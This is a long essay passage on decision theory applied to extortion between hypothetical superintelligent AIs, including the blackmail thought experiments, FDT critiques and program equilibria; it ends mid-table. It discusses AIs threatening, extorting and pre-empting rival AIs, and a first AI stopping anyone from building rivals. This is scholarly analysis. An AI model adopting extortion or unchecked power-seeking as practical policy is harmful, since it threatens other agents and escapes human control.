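A participant in the same discussion gave a general condition for trusting CDT. Here, an agent's strategy is a procedure that takes the agent's observations as input and returns an act. CDT and updateless decision theory agree if the world runs this procedure on different inputs in a fixed order and never returns to an earlier one. X's forecast breaks this condition because the world runs V's strategy on the input "X will fight unless you pay" twice, once when X works out what V would do and again when X arrives at V's star. The participant compared relying on CDT in such a case to applying a theorem when one of its assumptions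 is false, a common mistake in mathematics.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which sets out updateless decision theory, Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code and a record of all its memories and observations, and it must choose an output. From this point of view, V's choice doesn't reach back in time, because the same algorithm runs both in V and in X's forecast, which may have been made much earlier. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly distinguishes an agent from its decision algorithm, which is much smaller than the full agent and may have run many times before the agent was created.

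This answers the defender only if X's forecast depends on V's algorithm. If X commits itself 1,000 years before V exists, it may know little more than what young AIs are usually like. If most of them pay, X will probably threaten V too, whatever V would have done, and *b* will be almost as high as *a*. The critic's case is therefore strongest when the extorter can model its target in detail. If the extorter relies on how most targets behave, an updateless V may just be stubborn, because its refusal does little to prevent the threat.

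### The ultimatum game

In a 2018 Facebook discussion, people debated whether a CDT agent could escape this weakness by improving itself. Yudkowsky and Michael Cohen disagreed about whether it would matter if humanity built a superintelligent AI that shared human goals but used CDT. Cohen, who accepted the views of Yudkowsky's institute on almost everything else, was more than 99 per cent confident that such an AI would save humanity from extinction or something equally bad, and he trusted whatever agent it chose to turn into.

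Yudkowsky replied with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose a CDT agent makes the proposal to an LDT agent that predictably refuses anything below $9.99. The CDT agent can offer $9.99 and keep a cent, or offer less and get nothing, so it offers $9.99.

This is a hard bargain rather than a threat by the usual definition, because a refusal leaves the CDT agent no worse off than if they had never played. But the commitment works the same way. The LDT agent makes itself willing to lose money, just as X makes itself willing to fight, so that the other agent has to adapt.

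Cohen then asked whether an AI that can freely modify itself, at a time when no other advanced AI exists, could follow this reasoning and replace itself with an unexploitable AI before a dangerous rival appeared. Yudkowsky said no, because the CDT agent would predict that the LDT agent was going to ignore its attempt to be unexploitable and keep refusing offers below $9.99. It would therefore expect a successor that insists on $5 to get nothing and one that accepts a cent to get a cent. The CDT agent sees no connection between the successor it builds and the LDT agent's policy towards that successor, so it builds one that accepts a cent and is also exploitable.

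This claim is bolder than the critic's, because in the original argument the extorter commits first, while here it doesn't exist yet when the CDT agent makes its move. The extorter can be created later and still win if the CDT agent can foresee its policy and adapts to it in advance. But the CDT agent can escape extortion if it can't foresee the policy. It may well then build a successor that insists on half, and a later agent that ignores this will get nothing.

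Yudkowsky thought one could plausibly get away with a CDT agent for a limited first task, as long as it wasn't superintelligent in every domain, couldn't freely modify itself, and thought only about things fairly near in space, time and probability. An AI like that wouldn't try to work out what aliens might have committed themselves to.

An AI might also escape by questioning CDT instead of using it to judge the alternatives. In remarks added when he reposted the exchange, Dai said that an AI should ideally solve decision theory by doing good philosophy rather than by reasoning within its starting theory, though he thought it might do the philosophy badly. Yudkowsky had rejected this approach in 2012 because he doubted that anyone could know a program would answer a philosophical question correctly without knowing how to answer it themselves. The argument that the weakness survives self-modification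 therefore applies to an AI that uses CDT even to evaluate CDT, but much less to one that can be argued out of its starting theory.

### Who counts as a descendant?

Cohen replied that the LDT agent would have to know which agents to bully. It couldn't bully every agent created after the first CDT agent, because some humans have already been causal decision theorists, so that would include everybody. He asked whether an LDT AI would be treated as a sucker because its programmer had an ancestor who believed in CDT. Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents tend to converge on, and that it is about as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen said it could be almost anything, because a CDT agent would build whatever it expected its adversaries to treat well.

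Cohen considers two narrower definitions of "descendant" in a longer version of the argument on the AI Alignment Forum. Under the first, a descendant is any later agent with goals similar to those of a CDT agent. Since some humans have followed CDT, every AI with humanlike goals would be a victim. Under the second, a descendant is any agent that a CDT agent, or one of its descendants, created on purpose. That would include any AI to which a causal decision theorist had contributed research. Cohen concludes that if LDT agents bully Son-of-CDT, they must bully practically everyone, and doubts that they would.

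The objection is a good one, but its force depends on which rule X adopts. Here are three rules that X could adopt before V exists. The middle column shows what happens if V is a CDT agent that knows the rule and builds its successor accordingly:

| X's rule | X meets V's successor | X meets an agent that always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Demand 99 only from agents that would pay | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
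| Demand 99 from everyone and fight those who refuse | 199, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Demand 99 only from descendants of CDT agents and fight those who refuse | 199, 1 | 100, 100 |

Under the first rule, V can easily escape exploitation by building a successor that refuses. X will read the successor's program when they meet, so building it this way *causes* X to leave it alone, and a CDT agent can recognize that. To exploit V, X must be prepared to fight even a successor that always refuses.

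The third rule lets X do this without fighting every LDT agent it meets, but the rule needs a definition of "descendant". V's successor and an LDT agent might have identical programs, so X would have to tell them apart by their histories. Yudkowsky's answer that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm explains how X would recognise an agent that gives in, but not how it would recognise a refuser descended from V.

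X doesn't need a definition if it adopts the second rule and bullies everyone. Suppose one agent in four always refuses and the rest are successors of CDT agents. X gets an average of 100 from the first rule, 149.25 from the second and 174.25 from the third. The second rule beats the first as long as fewer than about half of all agents are refusers. So X might well do what Cohen thought implausible, at least if CDT agents and their successors are common.

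But that wouldn't show that V should have used a different theory. An agent that always refuses gets 0 from an X with the second rule, while V's successor gets 1. Refusal protects an agent only if X foresaw it in time to choose a milder rule.

The Alignment Forum essay also calls the treatment of Son-of-CDT *unfair* in a technical sense. Supporters of LDT usually set aside problems whose outcome depends on anything except the agent's behaviour in them, since any theory does badly against an adversary that hates people who use it. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* defends one-boxing with a similar distinction. It quotes a passage by the philosopher James Joyce in which Rachel, who has taken both boxes, explains that she isn't rich because she isn't the type the predictor rewards. Yudkowsky replies that the predictor rewards a choice, whatever reasoning produced it. V can use Rachel's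 excuse against the third rule, which punishes an agent for its ancestry, but not against the second, which treats all refusers alike and all payers alike. If LDT's supporters dismiss unfair problems when LDT does badly in them, they can't use one as evidence against CDT.

### Hiding the past and preventing rivals

Linda Linsefors, another participant in the Facebook discussion, asked how the LDT agent would know where Son-of-CDT came from. If Son-of-CDT could hide its history, or just leave the other agent uncertain about it, then it could make itself unexploitable with the right modifications. CDT would recommend hiding the history, because destroying the evidence has an ordinary causal effect on how others treat Son-of-CDT.

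This is a good defence against an X that spares agents with the right ancestry, but it doesn't help against one that fights everyone who refuses. X could also decide in advance to treat an agent with no verifiable history as a descendant of CDT. V might have trouble hiding its history, because light that left V's star before the rewrite may still be on its way to X, and an X able to reconstruct the past by simulation wouldn't need V's records. Still, Linsefors's reply means that X has to know about V's past as well as V's program, which is a lot to know about an agent in another solar system.

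Cohen separately objected that if the first superintelligent AI is powerful enough, it can prevent anyone from ever building a rival, leaving no one to exploit its decision theory. He added that the AI wouldn't have saved humanity unless it could do this, but admitted that relying on this point would concede a lot. The objection is a reasonable answer to the danger from a second AI built on Earth. It doesn't answer the original argument, because V can't prevent the creation of an alien AI that has already existed for a million years.

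### A pact between old and young

Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017) imagines that superintelligences might agree to ignore age. An AI wakes up near the centre of the galaxy and calculates that it is almost certainly not the first. A superintelligence even a few days older would have an overwhelming advantage, so the AI simulates the oldest one to negotiate its own surrender. The simulated elder says that it is frightened too, because it had no reason to think it was the first when it woke up. It is therefore in each AI's interest to promise to protect the values of weaker AIs that have made the same promise. The young AI accepts, since this gives it "complete equality with all previous superintelligences".

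In the case of X and V, the pact doesn't raise an agent's expected payoff if X would otherwise always threaten and V would always pay. An agent that doesn't know whether it will be X or V can expect 100 units under the pact. Without it, the agent has an even chance of 199 or 1, which also averages 100. The pact helps if threats sometimes lead to war, or if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A reader of the story noticed the second condition. An AI that values every paperclip equally doesn't meet it, and would rather have a 50.001 per cent chance of a universe full of paperclips than be certain of half a universe.

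Other readers doubted that age would matter so much. One argued that a superintelligence would soon run out of easy improvements and then grow only as fast as it could reach new stars, so a good location could matter more than an early start. Another thought the bargain would depend on weapons. If the weaker side could ruin nearly all of the stronger side's star systems, the two might split everything equally, but if it could ruin only its own systems, the stronger side could probably extort something from it. If neither could destroy anything quickly, the stronger side would take what it wanted.

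The elder in the story also makes a threat, promising to destroy any superintelligence that wouldn't have spared the civilisation that was going to build it. The young AI objects that the elder will have no reason to carry out the threat once it exists. The elder answers that it acts as though its choices could determine whether it ever comes to exist. The whole pact depends on this kind of reasoning. If X is older and has already learned how young and weak V is, it could get 199 units by breaking the agreement and only 100 by keeping it. X would keep the agreement only if it still followed the policy that looked best before it knew which of them was older.

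## Which decision theories give in to blackmail?

Decision theorists have compared their theories on three thought experiments called Mechanical Blackmail, Retro Blackmail and XOR Blackmail. In each, someone who is good at predicting the target asks it for money. Refusing costs the target money only if it has already received the demand, so whether it should pay depends largely on whether it should treat the demand as a settled fact.

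### A threat that carries itself out

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, analyse Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her target. She has written a program that, once started, will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program herself, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

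This case is similar to X's threat against V. The program binds the blackmailer just as X's source code binds X, and she does better by not threatening someone who would refuse.

Suppose the target receives a letter telling it that the program is running. A CDT agent pays because paying would cause it to lose $1,000, while refusing would cause it to lose $1,000,000. An EDT agent also pays because, once the letter has arrived, refusing is evidence that it will suffer the larger loss. The blackmailer can work this out beforehand, so she can safely threaten either agent.

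Functional decision theory (FDT), a member of the logical family, gives the opposite answer. The difference is easiest to see in how the three theories score an act *a* after an observation *o*. Here E(U) is expected utility and the bar means "given":

- EDT: E(U | *o*, act = *a*)
- CDT: E(U | *o*, do(act = *a*))
- FDT: E(U | do(output on *o* = *a*))

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means setting one variable directly and recomputing only what depends on it. A CDT agent sets its own physical act, so it recomputes only what the act causes. An FDT agent sets the output of its decision procedure, so it also recomputes any prediction that depends on that output. It considers what would happen if its procedure produced *a* when it received *o*, without taking *o* as given, because that output might change whether it would ever receive *o*.

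In Mechanical Blackmail, the FDT agent therefore compares two worlds. In one, its decision procedure leads it to pay, so it almost certainly gets the letter and loses $1,000. In the other, the procedure leads it to refuse, and it gets no letter. The agent refuses, and the blackmailer, foreseeing this, never sends the letter.

Real blackmailers make mistakes. Suppose she threatens everyone who would pay, and mistakenly threatens a refuser with probability *e*. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000 × *e* on average, so refusing is the better policy only if *e* is below 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an error rate of 0.09 per cent, at which refusing costs $900 on average. The FDT agent then refuses even with the letter in its hand, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that it is about to lose $1,000,000. (They also give 0.011 per cent as an error rate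 at which it would pay. But refusing would cost only $110 on average at that rate, so they presumably meant 0.11 per cent.)

V can afford to refuse a far less accurate predictor, because X demands nearly everything that V would lose in a war.

### Why a CDT agent turns down the cure

A CDT agent that foresaw Mechanical Blackmail would commit to refusing if it could. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) introduces Retro Blackmail to show that a CDT agent won't always make such a commitment, even if it gets the chance before anyone has made a threat.

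The target is an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who is very good at predicting AI systems has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the AI $150 million each. After he releases it, only a payment of $100 million from the AI can stop it. Events happen in this order:

1. The researcher obtains the AI's original source code.
2. The AI, which knows about the danger, gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay.
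3. The researcher works out from the original code what the AI did with that chance, and whether it would pay. He releases the virus only if he is confident that it would.
4. If he has released the virus, the AI either pays or lets the market crash.

It would plainly be better for the AI to be the kind that rewrites itself. The researcher would deduce this from the original code and keep the virus to himself. But here is how the choice looks to a CDT agent at step 2, in millions of dollars:

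| | The researcher's copy leads him to expect refusal | The researcher's copy leads him to expect payment |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rewrites itself | 0 | −150 |
| The AI leaves itself alone | 0 | −100 |

The copy is on the researcher's computer, so nothing the AI does now can physically affect what he concludes from it. A CDT agent therefore treats his conclusion as fixed. By its reasoning, rewriting its own code never helps, and costs it $50 million if the researcher expects payment. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

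The AI therefore doesn't modify itself. The researcher can tell from the original code that it will reason this way, so he releases the virus and collects $100 million. Letting the AI modify itself before he obtained the code wouldn't help if he was still going to obtain the original version. Son-of-CDT inherits this weakness because the rewrite can't change the original code, which is what the extorter examines.

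The updateless version of CDT that Soares and Fallenstein consider still pays in Retro Blackmail. It does refuse in a simpler version of the problem, where the researcher steals its current code, because its policy then causes his prediction. To refuse in Retro Blackmail, it would have to ignore the news that the virus is out and also recognise that the researcher's copy will decide as it does.

An EDT agent recognises this at step 2 without any help. Soares and Fallenstein don't work out its choice, but it follows from the definition of EDT. If the agent learns that it rewrites itself, it has excellent evidence that its copy does the same, so it expects to lose nothing. If it learns that it doesn't, it expects to lose $100 million. It therefore rewrites itself. But if it never got the chance to rewrite itself and then saw the virus, it would pay, for the same reason as in Mechanical Blackmail.

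### Paying for good news

In XOR Blackmail, EDT does worse than CDT. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use the problem to argue against EDT. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for his honesty finds out whether this is true, and predicts what she would do if he sent her a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains that he has sent it because exactly one of these statements is true:

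- She has no termites and will pay.
- She has termites and won't pay.

("XOR" is the logician's abbreviation for "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both.) There are four possible cases:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | Letter comes, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| She would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Letter comes, loses $1,000,000 |

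Each column shows that her policy has no effect on the termites. Being willing to pay just costs her $1,000 when the house is sound.

An agent receives a letter demanding $1,000, which is sent only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will refuse. Termites would cost her $1,000,000. An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying is evidence that she has no termites. A CDT agent refuses because paying can't remove termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because it thinks a different decision would have changed whether the letter came, but not whether there were termites.

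Soares and Fallenstein give an earlier version in which an AI believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter asks for $100 million. An AI that pays such letters loses $100 million in the 99.6 per cent of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. An AI that refuses loses $0.6 million on average.

Defenders of EDT answer many problems of this kind with the "tickle defence". They argue that an agent that knows itself well may already have noticed its inclination to act in a certain way, so the act itself gives it no further evidence. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) argues that this defence fails when the correlation between the act and the good outcome is perfect, as it is here. Even if the homeowner is quite sure that she will pay, she will still think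 that refusing would mean termites, because the letter is never wrong.

David Lewis, a philosopher who defended CDT, accused EDT of "managing the news". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with him, but note that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove his point, since FDT also recommends taking only one box there. XOR Blackmail is a better test, because FDT and EDT recommend different actions in it.

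The predictor is selling the homeowner the appearance of good news. He has no plans to harm the house, and her refusal leaves it exactly as it was, so this isn't really a threat, despite its name. A policy of refusing threats might therefore fail to protect an EDT agent from him.

### The choices compared

Assume that all the predictors are perfect, and add an updateless EDT agent, which chooses the policy that would be the best news before it has made any observations:

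| | Mechanical Blackmail | Retro Blackmail | XOR Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays. The program is already running, and paying costs less. | Leaves itself alone, then pays. A rewrite can't affect the researcher's copy. | Refuses. Paying can't remove termites. |
| EDT | Pays. Given the letter, refusing is worse news. | Rewrites itself and refuses. The rewrite is evidence that the copy would do the same. | Pays. Given the letter, paying is evidence of a sound house. |
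| Updateless EDT | Refuses. A policy of refusing is evidence that no letter will come. | Refuses. A policy of refusing is evidence that the researcher will expect refusal. | Refuses. Before the letter comes, the policy is no evidence about termites. |
| FDT | Refuses. The blackmailer's prediction depends on its output. | Refuses. The researcher's copy has the same output. | Refuses. Its output affects the letter but not the termites. |

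The row for updateless EDT follows from the theory's definition, assuming that willingness to pay isn't already correlated with termites. The FDT entry for Retro Blackmail is based on Soares and Fallenstein's analysis of updateless decision theory, which is closely related to FDT.

Updateless EDT and FDT agree on all three problems, so an agent can refuse blackmail without FDT's special way of imagining alternatives. It can instead judge each policy by what adopting it would be evidence of, provided it does so before the demand arrives. This matters for V because evidence is easier to define than FDT's logical dependence. But updateless EDT has its own difficulty, since an agent that counts all correlations may find its policy correlated with something irrelevant even before it sees anything.

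### Acting as you would have committed to act

An agent that wishes it had committed itself earlier could just act as though it had. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT partly on the grounds that if it is rational to commit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had. An agent that does this doesn't need to foresee the problem or spend resources on making the commitment.

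But a CDT agent that follows this advice has to decide how far back to imagine making the commitment. Soares and Fallenstein show this with an agent about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. The agent would commit to cooperating before it is copied but not afterwards, even though its preferences stay the same.

In Retro Blackmail, the AI can't make a commitment early enough to change what the researcher found. Its programmers could have done so by writing different code. The AI can still follow the rule by doing what they would have wanted to commit it to.

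The rule fails completely if the agents have no common causal past. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe that perform the same calculation. Neither influenced the other, and their makers may have discovered arithmetic independently. Similarly, two species might independently develop the same decision theory.

Suppose X has never received any information about V or V's makers. It studies decision procedures in the abstract, works out what agents with a certain procedure do when threatened, and decides to threaten them. V happens to have that procedure. No commitment to refuse, whether by V, its programmers or anyone before them, could have caused X to reach a different conclusion and not make the threat. So the advice to act as it would have committed to act gives V no reason to refuse.

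An FDT agent doesn't need such a moment. X's calculation and the agent's decision are the same function applied to the same input, so the agent imagines both changing together. Similarly, someone who sees one calculator's answer to a problem knows what another will display for the same problem.

The rule might still work if X had reconstructed V from the early state of the universe, because a different early state could have led to both a different V and a different reconstruction. But nobody existed then to make the commitment. The advice would have to be to act as one would have wanted to if one could have arranged the early universe, which is no longer very simple.

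### "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table"

Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that FDT, as presented by Yudkowsky and Soares, is wrong to refuse blackmail in some cases. Suppose you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer wants $1 to keep quiet. She predicts people extremely well but not infallibly, and you know that you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. FDT refuses because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

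He concedes that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts. The example also makes FDT agents seem less willing to pay than they are. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in a million refusers. If the blackmailer is right 99.99 per cent of the time, an FDT agent would pay the dollar. The disagreement is real, but when the stakes are this unequal, it arises only if the predictor is almost perfect.

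The LessWrong user dxu replied that Schwarz had assumed the "you" in the story was the real you. The story doesn't rule out that you are a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction. dxu argued that if you refuse, you are very probably that hypothetical person, and your refusal protects the real one. Soares and Fallenstein similarly describe the refusing agent as acting as if it can't tell whether it is seeing the virus or is part of somebody's prediction about seeing it.

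Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical. He roughly understood dxu's point but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice.

The strength of dxu's reply depends on how the blackmailer makes her predictions. If she runs a detailed simulation in which somebody reads the letter and has the same thoughts as you, you might reasonably wonder whether you are the real reader or the simulated one. Even a CDT agent could take this into account, at least if the simulated person cares about what happens to the real one. But if she uses a short proof or a rough model, nobody inside it is reading a letter. You then have no reason to wonder which reader you are, and the reply would persuade you only if you already accepted FDT.

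Another reader argued that if the predictor is infallible, an FDT agent can't end up holding the letter. The case in which the agent fares so badly would then be a contradiction, and asking what it should do there would be pointless. Schwarz replied that all his cases involved fallible predictors, so FDT agents could find themselves in them.

He also suggests making an agent refuse blackmail by changing what it wants. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather bring the blackmailer down with it than pay, so refusing becomes its best act by CDT's own standards. Blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. V's makers could likewise make it hate paying tribute more than it dislikes war. They would have to do this at the start, because a CDT agent facing Retro Blackmail would decline to make itself vengeful for the same reason that it declines the rewrite.

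### The bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a more general objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which is that FDT can violate a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that knows for certain what situation it is in and what it would get from each option should take the option with the highest payoff. V violates the principle if it is certain that X will attack and refuses anyway, because it chooses a payoff of 0 when it could have had 1 unit.

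He illustrates the principle with the Bomb problem. You must take one of two boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She left a note saying that she had predicted you would take the right box. She makes only one error in a trillion trillion predictions, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your example.

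CDT and EDT agents pay $100 and live. An FDT agent takes the left box because it reasons that if its procedure outputs "left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and put no bomb there. This policy saves the agent $100 and carries a one in a trillion trillion risk of death, so it is worth following unless the agent values its life at more than about $100 trillion trillion. But in this case the agent can see that there is a bomb in the left box, and it burns to death by following the policy.

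One reply on LessWrong was that the example doesn't specify whether the person the predictor simulated also read a note saying that the bomb was on the left. If so, someone reading the note should again wonder whether they are in the simulation. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a version in which the prediction is unambiguous. The boxes are transparent, and the predictor has forecast what you would do on seeing the bomb. FDT still recommends the left box.

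Defenders also reply that MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs principle would rule out some sensible behaviour. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, someone is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take them to the city if they will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once in the city, the hitchhiker knows for certain that keeping the money is better than paying, so an agent that follows the principle would keep it. The driver sees this in advance and leaves the agent to die.

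This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay. But someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs can say that the hitchhiker should want to be a person who pays, yet has no reason to pay after arriving safely. That sounds less strange if we consider the hitchhiker's character and act separately.

### Which act, or which agent?

Two different questions run through this whole dispute. One is which act is rational for an agent that has already received a threat. The other is which kind of agent does better overall. Mechanical Blackmail with an error rate of 0.09 per cent shows how far the answers can come apart:

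| | Average loss among agents holding the letter | Average loss among all agents the blackmailer considers |
|---|---|---|
| Payers | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refusers | $1,000,000 | $900 |

Everyone in the debate can accept these figures. Schwarz agrees that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to compare agents already in the same situation, however they got there. He admits he can't prove that this is the better test. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares move between judging acts and judging agents. A theory might judge agents by how well they do but judge acts by some other standard, just as some moral philosophers judge rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow the best rules.

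Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use, and CDT fails this test because agents who follow it would choose to stop using it if they could. They report that some causal decision theorists accept this and say that rationality can be inconsistent over time. They also suggest it would be odd to hope that your daughter never learns the correct theory of rationality, in case it makes her poorer.

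Which kind of agent does better also depends on the environment. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude environments that punish agents just for using FDT, which they consider unfair, but they acknowledge that they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz doubts that a neutral definition exists. A causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the outcome depends partly on the contents of a box that the agent can no longer affect.

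Schwarz also has a case where FDT seems to harm its followers without anybody punishing them. Someone is deciding whether to have children, which would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So an FDT agent has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent doesn't and has a better life. One reader replied that if every generation used FDT and faced the same choice, the argument would never explain how the family began. That is a problem if the father is certain to have reasoned the same way, but Schwarz only needs a significant chance that he did.

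X only needs to predict what V will do, rational or not, so it doesn't have to settle any of this. V's makers have to choose between the tests before they know what will happen to V, so the overall average seems the natural one for them to use. Once X's fleet has arrived, V might still wonder why it should care about an average that includes all the worlds where the fleet never came.

### If the algorithm had given a different answer

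The average is also harder to calculate than it looks. To know whether refusing would have prevented X's threat, V has to work out what X would have done if V's algorithm had given a different answer. But an algorithm's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If V's algorithm refuses, asking what would happen if it paid is like asking what would happen if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Philosophers call such suppositions *counterpossible*, and decision theorists call the problem of reasoning about them *logical counterfactuals*.

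Yudkowsky and Soares largely assume this problem away. Their formula needs a diagram of what in the world depends on the output of the agent's algorithm, and they take the diagram as given. They call finding such dependencies from observation "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT. They defend this by saying that people manage similar reasoning quite well. For example, mathematicians discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But those mathematicians don't know which one is, whereas V may already know that it refuses and still has to consider what would happen if it paid.

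Schwarz points out that any statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. If V's algorithm provably refuses, then "if it paid, X would make peace" is true, but so is "if it paid, X would turn into a round square", so this doesn't help V. Imagining a world with slightly different arithmetic doesn't help V either, since when MacAskill tries it, he gets a world without atoms.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that searches for proofs instead of using a diagram. In Retro Blackmail, it tries the possible outcomes from best to worst (losing nothing, $100 million or $150 million). For each outcome, it looks for a proof that some policy would lead to it. It can't prove that an agent that pays loses nothing, because the researcher would release the virus, but it can prove this for an agent that refuses, so it picks refusal. By finding this proof, the procedure identifies the researcher's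 copy and how the outcome depends on it.

The procedure can go wrong when it evaluates a simple agent. If the agent's entire program is "refuse", the procedure can prove that the agent never pays. It can therefore prove that the agent would lose nothing if it paid, since anything follows from a falsehood, and may then conclude that paying is the agent's best policy. Soares and Fallenstein note that this can't happen when the procedure evaluates its own choice, because if it proved that it wouldn't make a choice, it would immediately make that choice. But the procedure still needs a proof of what each policy leads to, and it may find none if the outcome depends on chance or if other agents are searching for proofs about the procedure. In a number-picking game in the same paper, it loses to a human who can't predict it.

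The biggest difficulty for V is that X's model of it will rarely be an exact copy. If two agents run the same algorithm, it seems clear enough that their outputs must change together, but it is much less clear what happens when the algorithms are only similar. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in another programming language, and what the agent's output implies about someone with only an imperfect model of it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also leaves the similarity of algorithms to future work.

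MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same algorithm if it means the opposite abroad. The machines alone don't determine what the sign means, and the problem could be much worse for an alien model of V.

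MacAskill also points out that many predictors don't model the agent's algorithm. Someone might predict people's choices in Newcomb's problem from whether they are Scottish or English. On the most natural reading of FDT, this is a mere correlation, and the agent should take both boxes. Likewise, if X threatens V because young AIs in that part of the galaxy usually pay, an FDT agent may well pay too. But extorters can range gradually from those using a crude rule of thumb to those using a real model of the agent, and he objects that FDT's advice must change abruptly somewhere along that range. One could answer that the prediction's dependence on the agent's algorithm might also come in degrees, but then V needs a way to measure it.

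Even with an exact copy, it is unclear what else changes when an agent imagines its algorithm giving a different answer to one problem. Schwarz asks whether the agent should hold its answers to other problems fixed. Suppose V refuses every extorter, including X. When V imagines paying X, it could imagine an algorithm that pays only X or one that pays every extorter. In the second case, V could count the other extorters' threats as a reason not to pay X, even if none of them would ever learn of the payment.

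Suppose X's model includes all of V's reasoning except the part where V considers that X is modelling it. V refuses because of that part. The model leaves it out and pays, so X sends its fleet, and refusing doesn't protect V. A slightly better model would have included that part and predicted the refusal, and X would have left V alone. Because X demands so much, refusal is the better policy if there is even a little more than a one in a hundred chance that X's model follows V's real answer. But to calculate that chance, V would have to work out how likely it is that the model's output would have been different if V had given an answer that it can't give, and no one has yet explained how to do this.

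## Does mutual transparency of programs rule threats out?

To judge whether refusing would protect it, V has to imagine its own algorithm giving an answer it can't give. Game theorists avoid this problem by leaving the choice to a player outside the program. In a *program game*, each player submits a program, the programs read each other's source code, and each program then chooses an action. Here the player is V's designer, who only has to compare the programs they could submit.

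In a *program equilibrium*, each player submits a program, and no player would gain by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004, and most later work uses it to explain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two CliqueBots, for example, are in equilibrium. Transparency alone does not rule threats out, because a program that can reward cooperation after reading another's code can punish refusal in the same way.

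### The folk theorem

A player's *minimax value* is the payoff it gets when the other players do their worst and it makes its best reply:

- X's minimax value is 100. The worst V can do is refuse, and X then gets 100 by keeping the peace.
- V's minimax value is 0. If X goes to war, V gets 0 whatever it does.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state Tennenholtz's main result, a "folk theorem", which is the game theorist's name for a theorem about which payoffs an equilibrium can produce. A set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players could produce it by acting independently, perhaps at random, and each player gets at least its minimax value. (The theorem restricts the players' programs to avoid cases where they never halt.)

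Suppose V pays with probability *q* and X fights with probability *w*. Their average payoffs are:

- X: (1 − *w*)(100 + 99*q*)
- V: (1 − *w*)(100 − 99*q*)

V never gets less than 0, so the only condition is that X gets at least 100. If X never fights, every value of *q* meets this condition, so there are equilibria for every division from (100, 100) to (199, 1). There are also wasteful equilibria, such as one in which V always pays but X still fights 49 per cent of the time, so that X gets 101.49 units on average and V gets 0.51. The theorem does exclude equilibria in which X always fights, because X could do better by submitting a program that never fights.

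### Two equilibria

Here are two pairs of programs that X and V might submit:

| | X's program | V's program | Result (X, V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | Keep the peace if V's program is exactly the one in this row, otherwise fight | Pay if X's program is exactly the one in this row, otherwise refuse | 199, 1 |
| Peace | Always keep the peace | Always refuse | 100, 100 |

Both players can submit the same program text, which has one branch for X and one for V and checks whether the other program is identical to itself. Neither program then needs to contain the other's whole text, which it could not do.

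To see whether these are equilibria, change one program at a time:

| | X submits something else | V submits something else |
|---|---|---|
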